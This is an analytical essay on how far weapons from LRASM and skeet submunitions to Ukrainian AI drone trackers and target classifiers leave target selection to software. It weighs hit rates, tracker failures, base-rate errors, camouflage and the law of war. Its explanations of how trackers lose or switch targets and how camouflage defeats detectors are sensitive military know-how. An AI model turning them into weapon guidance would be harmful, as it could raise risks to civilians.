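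A 2014 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva describes two colleagues who classified LRASM in opposite ways. One considered it autonomous because it selects and engages a target, while the other disagreed because a person selects the targets before launch. The post accepts both answers and raises the question of whether control should apply to the choice of ship or to the choice of the area where the ships are. The Pentagon's research agency has also varied its description, calling the planned missile "autonomous" (DARPA, 2013) and later "semi-autonomous" (DARPA, *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*).

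The two colleagues disagree partly about facts that aren't public. If the crew loads a description that fits only one particular cruiser, the missile has to recognise the ship they chose, but if the description fits any enemy warship, the missile selects the target. The test with three ships is consistent with either kind of description. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command, describes software that uses "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets". That suggests that the crew chooses the ship and the missile searches a fairly large area for it.

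The "semi-autonomous" label for lock-on-after-launch missiles looks harder to defend when they are compared with the Tomahawk anti-ship missile that the US Navy had in the early 1980s. Crews fired the Tomahawk at an enemy ship along a bearing, with an estimated range. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. Work classes this missile as autonomous, even though its crew also had a particular ship in mind. The main difference between it and a lock-on-after-launch missile seems to be the size of the search.

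LRASM may also have to search a larger area as its range increases. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives a range of about 1,000 miles for the newest version, against 200 to 300 for the first. At an assumed 500 miles an hour, the missile would take two hours to fly 1,000 miles, and by then a ship travelling at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,000 square miles. For a flight of 250 miles, the circle would be about 700 square miles. The new version can exchange information with satellites, so a crew could correct the ship's position during the flight, but the designers also want the missile to work when an enemy jams its links.

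Gubrud would ban LRASM outright. For weapons that are less than fully autonomous, he suggests requiring an accountable operator to make any necessary decision about whether the sensor data show the target already selected, and keeping an encrypted record of that decision. A missile that has lost contact with its crew could not meet that requirement.

### Submunitions over a chosen group

With some weapons, a crew chooses a group of vehicles and leaves the weapon to divide its attack among them. The American CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, flies to a point above the group and releases 40 small submunitions called skeets. Each skeet uses its own laser and infrared sensors to look for an armoured vehicle, without a person pointing the laser, and attacks if it finds one.

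The rectangle under the skeets and the match to an armoured vehicle together replace the laser spot. Under the US directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, but a general class such as a model of tank does not. Work notes that some readers thought such weapons broke the policy because nobody had selected the individual vehicles, but he answers that selecting the group is enough.

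The small area and short delay support him. Work gives the ideal area as 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. With one stray lookalike per square kilometre, the chance of finding any in a rectangle that size is only about 7 per cent. But stray vehicles aren't always scattered at random, and fleeing families may crowd the same road as retreating tanks.

Once the skeets are out, nobody can realistically call off the attack. Work points out that they attack within seconds, and that supervising each one would take 40 operators. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve each skeet's attack, but a weaker one against supervision in general, because one person could watch the whole group until the dispenser opens if the weapon had a link for calling it off. Article 36 reports that defenders of similar sensor-fuzed weapons usually argue that the operator understands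 the sensor and controls where and for how long it works.

### Waiting for a radar signal

Israel's Harpy circles while it searches for enemy radar signals, so nobody needs to have seen a target before launch. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reports that the weapon dates from the 1990s and that Israel has sold it to China and others. The radar's signal guides the Harpy as a laser spot would, so in a sense the enemy crew marks the target by switching the radar on and can remove the mark by switching it off.

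In the strip example, the delay began when the crew lost sight of the truck. The Harpy's users may not have sighted a particular radar before launch. In that case, they cannot measure the delay from a sighting or ask how likely the weapon is to hit the chosen radar, but they can still ask how likely it is to hit a radar that is a lawful target.

The United States tried something similar against less distinctive targets. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small cruise missile that could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for mobile missile launchers and other targets in its library. According to Work, it passed its tests, but defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search became wider or longer. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2005.

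### The same weapon in different surroundings

The US Navy did field a weapon that nobody aimed at a particular target. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, sat on an anchor, listened for Soviet submarines, and released a torpedo if it detected one. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because no civilian vessels operated at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. CAPTOR had as little human supervision as the cancelled cruise missile, but there were far fewer things nearby that it could mistake for a target.

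In its doctrine note *JDN 2/11* (2011), the British Ministry of Defence judged that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around, and that data from Brimstone would apply directly. It expected this to be of little help in crowded cities and coastal waters. Article 36 objected that the note gave no guidance on how to limit targets and surroundings so that people keep meaningful control of each attack.

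Whether a weapon is only guiding itself to a target or also selecting one therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its design. A missile that searches for one ship in an empty sea is, for practical purposes, only finding its way to a target that people chose. In a shipping lane, the same missile with the same instructions may have to select among several ships. A better seeker makes this less likely by reducing the number of objects that match, and more recent information does so by reducing the area to search.

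Even with no other vessels nearby, a CAPTOR mine would have sunk a submarine that nobody had chosen. When people do aim a weapon at one target, officials can't determine at the time of purchase whether it will hit that target, because this also depends on where crews fire it and how long ago they last saw the target.

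## When image-tracking software replaces the laser spot

The operators of many attack drones in Ukraine see the target until shortly before impact. An operator watches live video from the drone's camera, puts a cursor on a truck and flips a switch. Software on the drone then steers it to the truck, even if the radio link fails. This is the closest modern equivalent of laser designation, because a person has looked at one particular object and marked it. But the mark is on a video image, and the software has to find the truck again in every new image.

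### Why jamming made this attractive

Most of these drones are small quadcopters carrying explosives. Pilots fly them using goggles that show the camera's view, so soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot needs a radio link to receive the video and send commands, and a jammer can drown out both by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone therefore tends to lose its link as it reaches the most valuable targets. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

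Even a working link can delay the signal by two or three seconds, and a truck driving at 15 metres a second covers 30 to 45 metres in that time. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

A tracker is software that follows one marked object from video frame to video frame, and it needs no link to the pilot once the pilot has marked the target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot and his navigator compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on a building, and handed control to a drone called Bumblebee. The drone lost contact with them on the way down but still hit the building's outer wall. It is unclear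 whether it harmed the Russian drone team they believed was inside.

A drone can also defeat jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a Ukrainian technology company, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had worked far better than AI. Cables add weight, can snag, and limit the drone's range, but they show that jamming doesn't force an army to give up control over the last part of the flight.

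### What happens after the pilot flips the switch

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a tracking module, made up of a camera and a small computer board, for roughly $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck in the video while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. With VGI-9, a rival system, a pilot who still has a link to the drone can nudge it towards a weaker part of a tank.

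The New York Times watched a test of a third system, Underdog, made by NORDA Dynamics. A pilot marked a black SUV on a farm road and took his hands off the controls, and the drone dived at the car. He took over again just before impact and repeated the exercise for half an hour. The drone kept following the car when the driver turned. The newspaper points out that this was an easy test because the car was alone, in daylight, and always in the camera's view.

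The test also shows that a pilot with a working link can call off an attack later than a soldier with a laser-guided bomb can. At Borysivka the link failed during the dive, so the crew could no longer call off the attack.

### How widely armies use it, and how often it hits

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny share of the nearly two million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using such drones at scale by early June 2025.

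The numbers then rose quickly. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules. That was enough for fewer than 2 per cent of the three million FPV drones that Ukraine's military expected that year, according to *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025), though other companies also supplied modules. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range winged drones to 2026, when the winged drones began hitting Russian supply convoys.

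The Hornet is one of those winged drones. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can also detect targets by itself, so these figures don't show how often a pilot had marked the target first.

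A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee advertises direct hits in over 70 per cent of attacks, according to the New York Times. The Fourth Law's chief executive told UNITED24 Media that the company's TFL-1 module makes drone strikes two to four times as effective for 10 per cent more money. Both claims come from companies selling the products, and "effective" could mean several things.

RBC-Ukraine, summarising a report in Le Monde, says the first ten test launches with TFL-1 all hit their targets. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system with a 75 per cent hit rate would still hit ten targets in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

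CSIS gives the most widely quoted estimate, that the software raises the drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on this estimate in interviews. They also said that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which is roughly what those percentages imply. The estimate is based on experienced people's impressions rather than a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. A drone counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", even if it hits the wrong end of a tank.

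Technicians, including a captain in one of Ukraine's most technically advanced brigades, told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A drone pilot named Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on uneven ground. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer also described problems with moving targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

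Yet trackers have hit moving targets in combat. In April 2025 a Bumblebee struck a moving armoured vehicle that carried its own jammer, and a second Bumblebee immobilised it. The high estimates and the complaints can both be right if the software mostly helps average pilots hit large targets despite jamming, while an expert with a clear signal still does better than the software.

These hit rates don't show how often a drone struck an object other than the one the pilot marked. A drone that crashes in a field and one that hits the car next to the target both count as failures, but only the second has attacked something nobody chose.

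### How a tracker follows a truck

Trackers differ in detail, but a typical learned one works like this:

1. **Store.** When the pilot marks the truck, a neural network turns that patch of the image into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance.
2. **Search.** In the next frame, the software looks around the truck's last position and calculates a similar list for each candidate patch.
3. **Match.** It moves the mark to the patch whose numbers are most similar to the stored ones.
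4. **Update.** It may add the new view to what it has stored, because the truck looks different as it turns or gets closer.

Engineers train the network on videos in which people have outlined the same object in many frames, until the network produces similar numbers for two views of the same object and dissimilar numbers for views of different objects.

Matching is easiest when little changes between frames. At 30 frames a second, a 7-metre truck driving at 15 metres a second moves only half a metre between frames, so its position alone is almost enough to identify it as the same truck.

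Updating the stored view matters because the target looks larger as the drone flies towards it. If the camera has 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, the side of a truck near the middle of the picture is about 6 pixels wide at 400 metres and 56 at 40 metres. The first stored view therefore contains almost no detail. "If the target is only a few pixels in size, detection reliability drops quickly," a National Guard programmer says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A tracker that never updates may soon fail to recognise the truck, but one that updates too readily may store something else by mistake. A laser seeker avoids this problem because the code in the light is the same at every distance.

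A soldier keeps the laser spot physically on the truck, whereas tracking software places its mark by inferring which pixels show the same object as in the previous frame. The pilot can check that inference on the screen while the link works, but once the link drops, nobody can correct or withdraw the mark.

One advantage of the tracker is that the pilot marks the target in the drone's own video, so a misaligned sight can't put the mark on the wrong object, as it can with a laser.

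### How the mark ends up on something else

The mark can drift onto the background. If the patch around the truck includes some hedge, each update may store a little more hedge, until the hedge matches the stored image better than the truck does. Combat footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites it as an example of glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode. The footage is consistent with drift, but it can't show what went wrong in the software.

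The mark can also jump to a similar object, especially when the target passes behind something. Suppose the software scores each match from 0 to 1. The marked truck scores 0.90, another truck of the same model scores 0.84, and a bush scores 0.30. When the marked truck drives behind a barn, the second truck becomes the best match, so the mark moves to it and the software stores a new view of it. When the first truck comes out a few seconds later, it scores only 0.86 and the second scores 0.95, so the mark stays on the second truck. A rule that rejects any match below 0.80 wouldn't have prevented this.

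Researchers call such lookalikes "distractors". Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, name them as a key challenge for trackers built on SAM2, a widely used model for outlining objects in video. They redesigned the part of the software that decides which views to store, and built a set of test videos with many distractors. Their method reduced drift towards lookalikes and made the tracker better at finding an object again after something had hidden it. It improved one real-time tracker by 11 per cent, but a tracker for small devices by only 4 per cent. The second result is the relevant one for cheap drones, which can't carry a powerful computer.

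*SAMITE* (2025) reports results for a similar tracker on LaSOT, a standard collection of long videos. The full system estimated the object's centre to within 20 pixels in 81.4 per cent of frames, compared with 77.8 per cent without its new components. The errors in the other 18.6 per cent include loose outlines and brief losses as well as complete switches to another object, so that figure is not the chance of hitting the wrong object.

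*SAMITE* also shows how one of the best competing trackers fails. In one video, the target is the middle coin of several, and the competitor loses it when a hand carries another coin across it. In another, a horse leaves the picture and the competitor doesn't recognise it when it returns. The researchers chose these examples to show their own tracker's strengths, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that a modern tracker can fail in good, unjammed video of everyday objects.

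In a third kind of failure, which combines the other two, the tracker loses the target completely, searches a wider area, and finds the wrong object. An armed drone that is already diving has only seconds to find the right one, and it will hit something unless its designers have given it a way to break off the attack.

### A small risk every second

Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance in each second that the tracker switches to another object. This number is invented for illustration. If the chance is the same in every second and the tracker never switches back, the chance *P* that it has switched after *t* seconds is:

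*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

Here *p* is the chance per second. For 20 seconds, this gives:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

So a risk that looks negligible in any one second becomes about 9.5 per cent over 20 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 400 metres, the maximum range of early versions of Underdog's tracking. By summer 2025, the range had grown to 2,000 metres, which takes 100 seconds to cover at the same speed.

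| Chance of switching per second | Over 20 seconds (400 metres) | Over 100 seconds (2,000 metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% |

A longer range lets the pilot hand over to the tracker before the drone reaches the jammers, but it also gives the tracker more time to go wrong. The pilot can correct the tracker only while the link works. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, at the edge of a portable jammer's range, the drone needs another 15 seconds to reach the target. At a risk of 0.5 per cent per second, the chance that the tracker goes wrong in that time is about 7 per cent.

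The risk arises mostly when the target passes another vehicle or disappears behind a building. On an empty farm road, the tracker has no similar car to switch to, which partly explains why the SUV test went so well. A pilot who knows this can wait for a clear stretch of road before handing over to the tracker, but can't know what other vehicles will enter the picture after the link fails.

### When finding the target again becomes choosing a new one

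If the marked truck disappears behind a barn for three seconds, it can travel up to 45 metres, so its last position is no longer enough to identify it. The software has to rely on appearance. If two trucks of the same model are within 45 metres of that position when tracking resumes, the software may have no good way to tell which one the pilot marked.

The target can still reasonably be called human-selected. The pilot looked at one truck and judged that it was a target, and the software's task is to find that truck. If the weapon hits another truck, the pilot's mark shows that this was a mistake. No such mark exists for a drone that finds targets by itself. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a drone of this kind carried out a deadly strike in July.

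The area is also small, about 0.006 square kilometres for a circle with a radius of 45 metres. Even with ten similar vehicles per square kilometre, it would contain only 0.06 of them on average. A soldier with a laser can also lose sight of a truck behind a barn and then mark the wrong truck when one comes out.

The UN expert group's exclusion for specific targets seems to support this view. Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike, and both Underdog and the Bumblebee require a person to mark the target before the attack.

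The comparison with the soldier also supports the opposing argument. A soldier who looks for the truck again can remember what it was carrying and which way it was heading, and can decide not to mark anything if two trucks look alike. The tracker relies mainly on the truck's appearance and last known movement. After the barn hides the truck, software alone confirms that this is the truck people assessed, a step Sari calls individuation.

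Some systems also combine the pilot's mark with categories the software has learned. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot, call sign Mex, who says his guidance system has a "memory bank" trained on cars, motorcycles and other objects. He says that if he sets his mark while still two or three kilometres from a car, the system "will already adjust to it". UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes a TFL-1 mode tuned for armoured targets.

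This kind of adjustment corrects a shaky hand when only one car is in the picture, but when two cars are side by side, the software may select which one to treat as the pilot's target. The pilot has then chosen a small area and the software has selected a car within it, much as a missile that locks on after launch finds a ship in its search area.

The risk that the software will track the wrong object depends on what else is nearby. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes an interceptor that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. The operator clicks on an attack drone, and the interceptor's software recognises it again on approach. Over open country at night, there may be nothing else in the air that resembles it, and if there is, it is probably another attack drone. The risk is much greater on a village street, where the software could mistake a parked civilian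 car for the target.

When the software loses a target and finds it again, it makes a new selection if more than one object within the weapon's reach matches what it has stored and no person can check which is the right one. For example, a pilot might mark one truck on a road with several of the same model, and the software might lose it and search for it ten seconds later with no one able to check the result. Tracking a lone truck without a break involves no new selection.

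Designers could keep the attack closer to the pilot's choice by making the drone break off when it loses the track, or when a second candidate scores almost as well as the first. The laser-guided Maverick already breaks off when it loses the spot. The drone would miss more targets as a result, especially on crowded or obstructed roads, where it would break off most often. These rules also wouldn't prevent every mistake. In the example with the barn, the second truck was the only good match when the mark jumped to it, so a rule based on close scores wouldn't have stopped the attack. The software would also have needed to treat the first truck's disappearance as a reason to stop.

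## When a trained classifier chooses the target

A tracker can follow a truck only after a pilot has marked it. A trained classifier can run on the same kind of small computer and find a truck in the video by itself, so a drone with this software doesn't need a pilot to choose the target.

A classifier is software that engineers train on examples to assign what a sensor detects to a category. In a typical design, a neural network searches each video frame, draws boxes around possible objects, and gives each box a category and a score between 0 and 1, such as "tank, 0.91". The weapon discards any box that scores below a threshold its designers chose. If several boxes remain, another rule picks one, perhaps the one with the highest score or the one in the category that planners ranked as most valuable. A tracker then follows that object until impact.

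### What happens to each feature of designation

A person using a laser designator marks the one object to be struck. When a trained classifier picks the target, the officer who launches the drone chooses only a category of target, an area and a period, and the classifier's match determines what the drone strikes, when and where.

Software, rather than a soldier, keeps the target marked. As with a tracker, a person can withdraw the mark only while the drone has a working link.

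Investigators can still find out who launched the drone, and they may recover a list of target categories from its computer, but they won't find a record of anyone choosing the vehicle it struck. A laser-guided bomb only has to steer toward the target a person has marked, whereas much of the drone's task is choosing between targets.

An engineer can read the Harpy's library of radar signals, but a classifier contains no such list. Training sets the numbers that determine what it counts as a tank. Nobody has written out the resulting rule, and it may depend on something other than the tank itself.

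For more than 25 years, researchers have tested target recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Modern networks identify the right vehicle about 99 per cent of the time. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

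The ground around each vehicle evidently revealed its type. A network that received only the central square scored 98.5 per cent, so the vehicle itself was informative too. A network can therefore reach 99 per cent by recognising vehicles, patches of ground, or both, and the score doesn't show which.

### Errors that have no distance

Engineers measure a laser-guided bomb's error in metres from the aimpoint. A weapon with a classifier can hit its aimpoint exactly and still hit the wrong target, for example if the classifier has mistaken a delivery van for a military vehicle. Testers therefore have to measure the share of military vehicles that the classifier detects and the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags. The number of mistaken attacks also depends on how many military and civilian vehicles are in the area.

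Suppose an area holds 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. The classifier detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones:

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct selections

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 false selections

On average, then, 10 of the 19.5 selections, or about 51 per cent, are false. A drone that attacked one at random would be slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one.

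This classifier's developers might never notice a problem, because on a test range with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, 99 per cent of its selections would be correct (0.95 ÷ 0.96). That percentage differs in use only because the mix of vehicles is different.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Correct selections | False selections | Share of selections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
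| 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 91% |

In general, the share of correct selections is:

*dM* / (*dM* + *fC*)

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the rate of false flags, and *M* and *C* are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles. Most selections are correct only if *d*/*f* is larger than *C*/*M*. In the example, *d*/*f* is 95 and *C*/*M* is 100, so slightly fewer than half of the classifier's selections are correct. For nine in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 950. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives the same limit for tools that predict violent crime. If 1 per cent of people would commit such a crime, a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag them as to flag anyone else for half of its flags to be right.

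This is elementary probability, but people easily forget it when a detector has done well elsewhere. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) studied detectors that researchers use to build datasets automatically. Anyone who judged one detector by two pools in which true cases were common would have expected 95.5 per cent of its selections in a third pool to be correct, but the measured figure was 18.3 per cent. A formula of the kind above came within 3.3 per cent of the measured results in all three pools.

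Huang and colleagues also point out that nobody can identify a detector's false positives using only a dataset that the detector defined. An army would have the same problem if it counted its successes from its drones' reports, because every van that a drone had misclassified as a tank would be counted as one.

Adding a thousand lorries to the valley would not affect a laser seeker, because they would not reflect correctly coded light unless the beam spilled onto one of them.

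### When the place or the angle changes

The rates in the example are averages from a test, and a classifier may do much worse elsewhere. Shaya also used a newer collection of radar images, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. A network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil identified the right type 97 per cent of the time on new images from the same surroundings. On images from a factory site, a town and woodland, it was right 23 per cent of the time. Removing the background raised this to 31 per cent, so the ground that had helped the network in the familiar places contributed to its errors in the new ones.

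The viewing angle mattered almost as much. In a separate experiment, networks scored 83 to 89 per cent when tested at the single downward angle they had trained on. On average, accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Shaya gave each network only 230 images per vehicle type, to keep the comparison fair, so a richer collection would presumably improve accuracy at every angle. The scores also count confusing two models of car as an error, which wouldn't matter to a commander, so they can't be converted into a rate of wrongful strikes. But they do show that a score from one place and angle predicts little about accuracy at another.

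Collecting training images from a new angle for only some vehicle types can make a network worse at recognising the others from that angle. When most types had training images from the test angle and a few didn't, the network got those few right only 9 per cent of the time at a 45-degree gap, compared with 22 per cent when no type had such images. It mislabelled most of them as types that did. A similar error could occur with a lorry that has a home-made steel cage on top, or with any vehicle that crews have altered since engineers collected the training images. A 2025 review, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, lists new types of target, unfamiliar imaging conditions and jamming among the problems a recognition system must handle.

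Some tests don't measure whether a model can tell military objects from civilian ones, the distinction that matters most in law. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) examined how well publicly available models would perform a military task. To make models trained on civilian pictures comparable, it merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one class called "vehicle". This is a sensible way to test whether a model can detect vehicles, but a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a tank from a bus.

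### Camouflage and deception

The Dutch research organisation TNO has measured how camouflage affects a detector's accuracy. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how accurately it named and outlined vehicles. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or specialised camouflage.

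The team then used an image-editing model to paint artificial camouflage onto the training photographs. That raised the score to 69.9, recovering a bit less than half of the loss. Covering parts of the photographs with black bars raised it to 62.6, so practice with half-hidden vehicles accounted for much of the benefit. Image editing worked well for branches and netting. But for specialised camouflage, which is rare in the training data of general image models, the editing method that performed best overall lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. It stopped lowering the score once the team gave the image editor real examples to learn from.

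Stein and colleagues tested a single detector on a small set of images from the web. These were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to find. Finding a vehicle is harder for a drone looking down from 400 metres. All the vehicles were military, so the experiment is better evidence about confusing one tank with another than about confusing a tank with a bus.

Camouflage can endanger civilians even if the classifier flags no more civilian vehicles than before. If camouflage cuts the detection rate in the earlier example from 95 to 50 per cent, and the classifier still wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, there are 5 correct selections and 10 false ones, so two thirds are false. The designers could lower the threshold to find more of the hidden tanks, but the classifier would then flag more civilian vehicles as well.

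An enemy can also design patterns to mislead a network. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that such patterns kept working over a range of distances and weather conditions, and *VFACamou* (2026) describes patterns intended to mislead both networks and people watching from a drone. Camouflage and decoys have always deceived people too, but with a laser-guided munition the enemy has to deceive the person aiming the laser, because paint on a truck doesn't change the laser code that the munition follows.

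### High scores and doubt

A score of 0.91 does not necessarily mean a 91 per cent chance that the classifier is right. Many classifiers divide a total of 1 among the categories they were trained on, so even an object that belongs to none of them is given a category, sometimes with a high score. A score for "tank" that was accurate on a test range full of tanks will also be too high in an area full of delivery vans, because tanks make up a smaller share of the objects there.

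The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a weapon that selects people or vehicles needs some way to register doubt and hold back. Accurate recognition doesn't guarantee this. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five openly available models on images of battlefield first aid. They recognised the treatment in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, and did worse when it was only partly visible. Some questions had no supportable answer, so the models should have declined to answer them. The best recogniser, Qwen2-VL-7B, declined correctly only 26 per cent of the time. The larger InternVL3-38B recognised fewer treatments (74 per cent) but declined correctly 93 per cent of the time.

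An army that compared only recognition scores would have bought the first model. The test used medical questions, so its percentages don't apply to targeting, but designers make the same choice between recognising more and holding back more often when they set a weapon's threshold.

### The same mistake in every copy

If each of 100 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a certain model of van for an army truck, about one of them will make the mistake. Because few soldiers share the error, a colleague will often catch it. If a classifier wrongly flags that model, all 100 drones with the same software may attack it in similar conditions. The drones' average error rate across all vehicles could be the same as the soldiers', but their errors would be concentrated on people who drive that van.

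This also limits what an army can gain by checking twice. Suppose the weapon in the base-rate example attacks only after two looks agree. If the errors were independent, the detection rate would fall to about 90 per cent (0.95²) and the false-flag rate to 0.01 per cent (0.01²), leaving 9 correct selections and 0.1 false ones. But a van that resembles an army truck in one video frame will probably resemble it in the next, and a second drone with the same software provides hardly any independent check.

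Even a different network may not be independent if it learned from the same pictures. Shaya found that networks relied on the background every time they were retrained from a new random start. A network with a different design also relied on it, as did a small network with no previous training on other images.

Shared software does let engineers correct a mistake in every drone with one update once they understand it, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But somebody has to discover the mistake first, and a drone without a link may not send back any pictures of what it hit.

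### What a camera can see and what the law asks

A classifier that never confused one type of vehicle with another could still select unlawful targets, because whether a vehicle may lawfully be attacked depends on more than its type. A farmer's pickup is a lawful target while it is carrying shells to the front, but an army ambulance collecting the wounded is not. Attackers also may not strike soldiers who are surrendering, or who are too badly wounded to fight and have stopped trying to, so a soldier who was a lawful target can become protected within a minute while wearing the same uniform.

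Some of these facts are visible. A camera that is close enough will show raised hands or a motionless body, and engineers could train software to look for them. The training would require many realistic examples, including images taken from odd angles and in bad light. The first-aid test suggests that recognition gets worse when the key detail is partly hidden. A wounded soldier lying still may also look much like one taking aim.

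Other facts, such as what is inside a truck, aren't in the picture. A person watching the drone's video can't see them either but can wait or ask troops nearby, which a classifier that receives only images can't do.

Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that obeying the law of war takes situational awareness and judgement that only humans have and that robots were unlikely to acquire soon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, find the defence of this argument convincing. Software has improved enormously since Heyns made his forecast about robots. His point about awareness holds up better, because even software that reads an image perfectly doesn't supply facts the camera didn't record.

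### How much do newer models help?

A network trained on many radar images can rely more on the background than one that started from ordinary photographs. Shaya compared a network of the second kind with SARATR-X, which its developers trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed from the image, SARATR-X still identified the right MSTAR type 79 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the other network. The two scored the same on complete images, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

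In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez (2026) adapted a model that answers questions about images, and reports 98 per cent accuracy in identifying detailed features of targets. But the test images come from MSTAR, so this figure has the same weakness as the older 99 per cent. It would mean much more if the model did as well on vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

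None of these studies tested the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026. Such a model might well notice sacks of flour, a white flag or children beside the road, which a classifier with a fixed list of vehicle categories leaves out, and it could combine the picture with a written report about the depot. For now, it would be difficult to run on a cheap drone. The small Nvidia computers that investigators have found in Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars, and a drone can't use a bigger computer elsewhere if the enemy is jamming its link.

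### The case for the classifier

People misidentify targets too, and a laser-guided weapon then hits the wrong target accurately. According to a 2025 New York Times article, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, laser-guided bombs and satellite-guided missiles "have often struck the wrong places", killing civilians, often without anyone being held accountable. Arkin's argument that machines don't feel fear or anger applies here. Identifying targets also takes skill, and Ramirez writes that an analyst may need months of training and years of practice to recognise vehicles in radar images. A classifier doesn't get tired in the tenth hour of a shift, and engineers can run a hundred thousand test images through the exact software that will be deployed, which nobody can do with a soldier.

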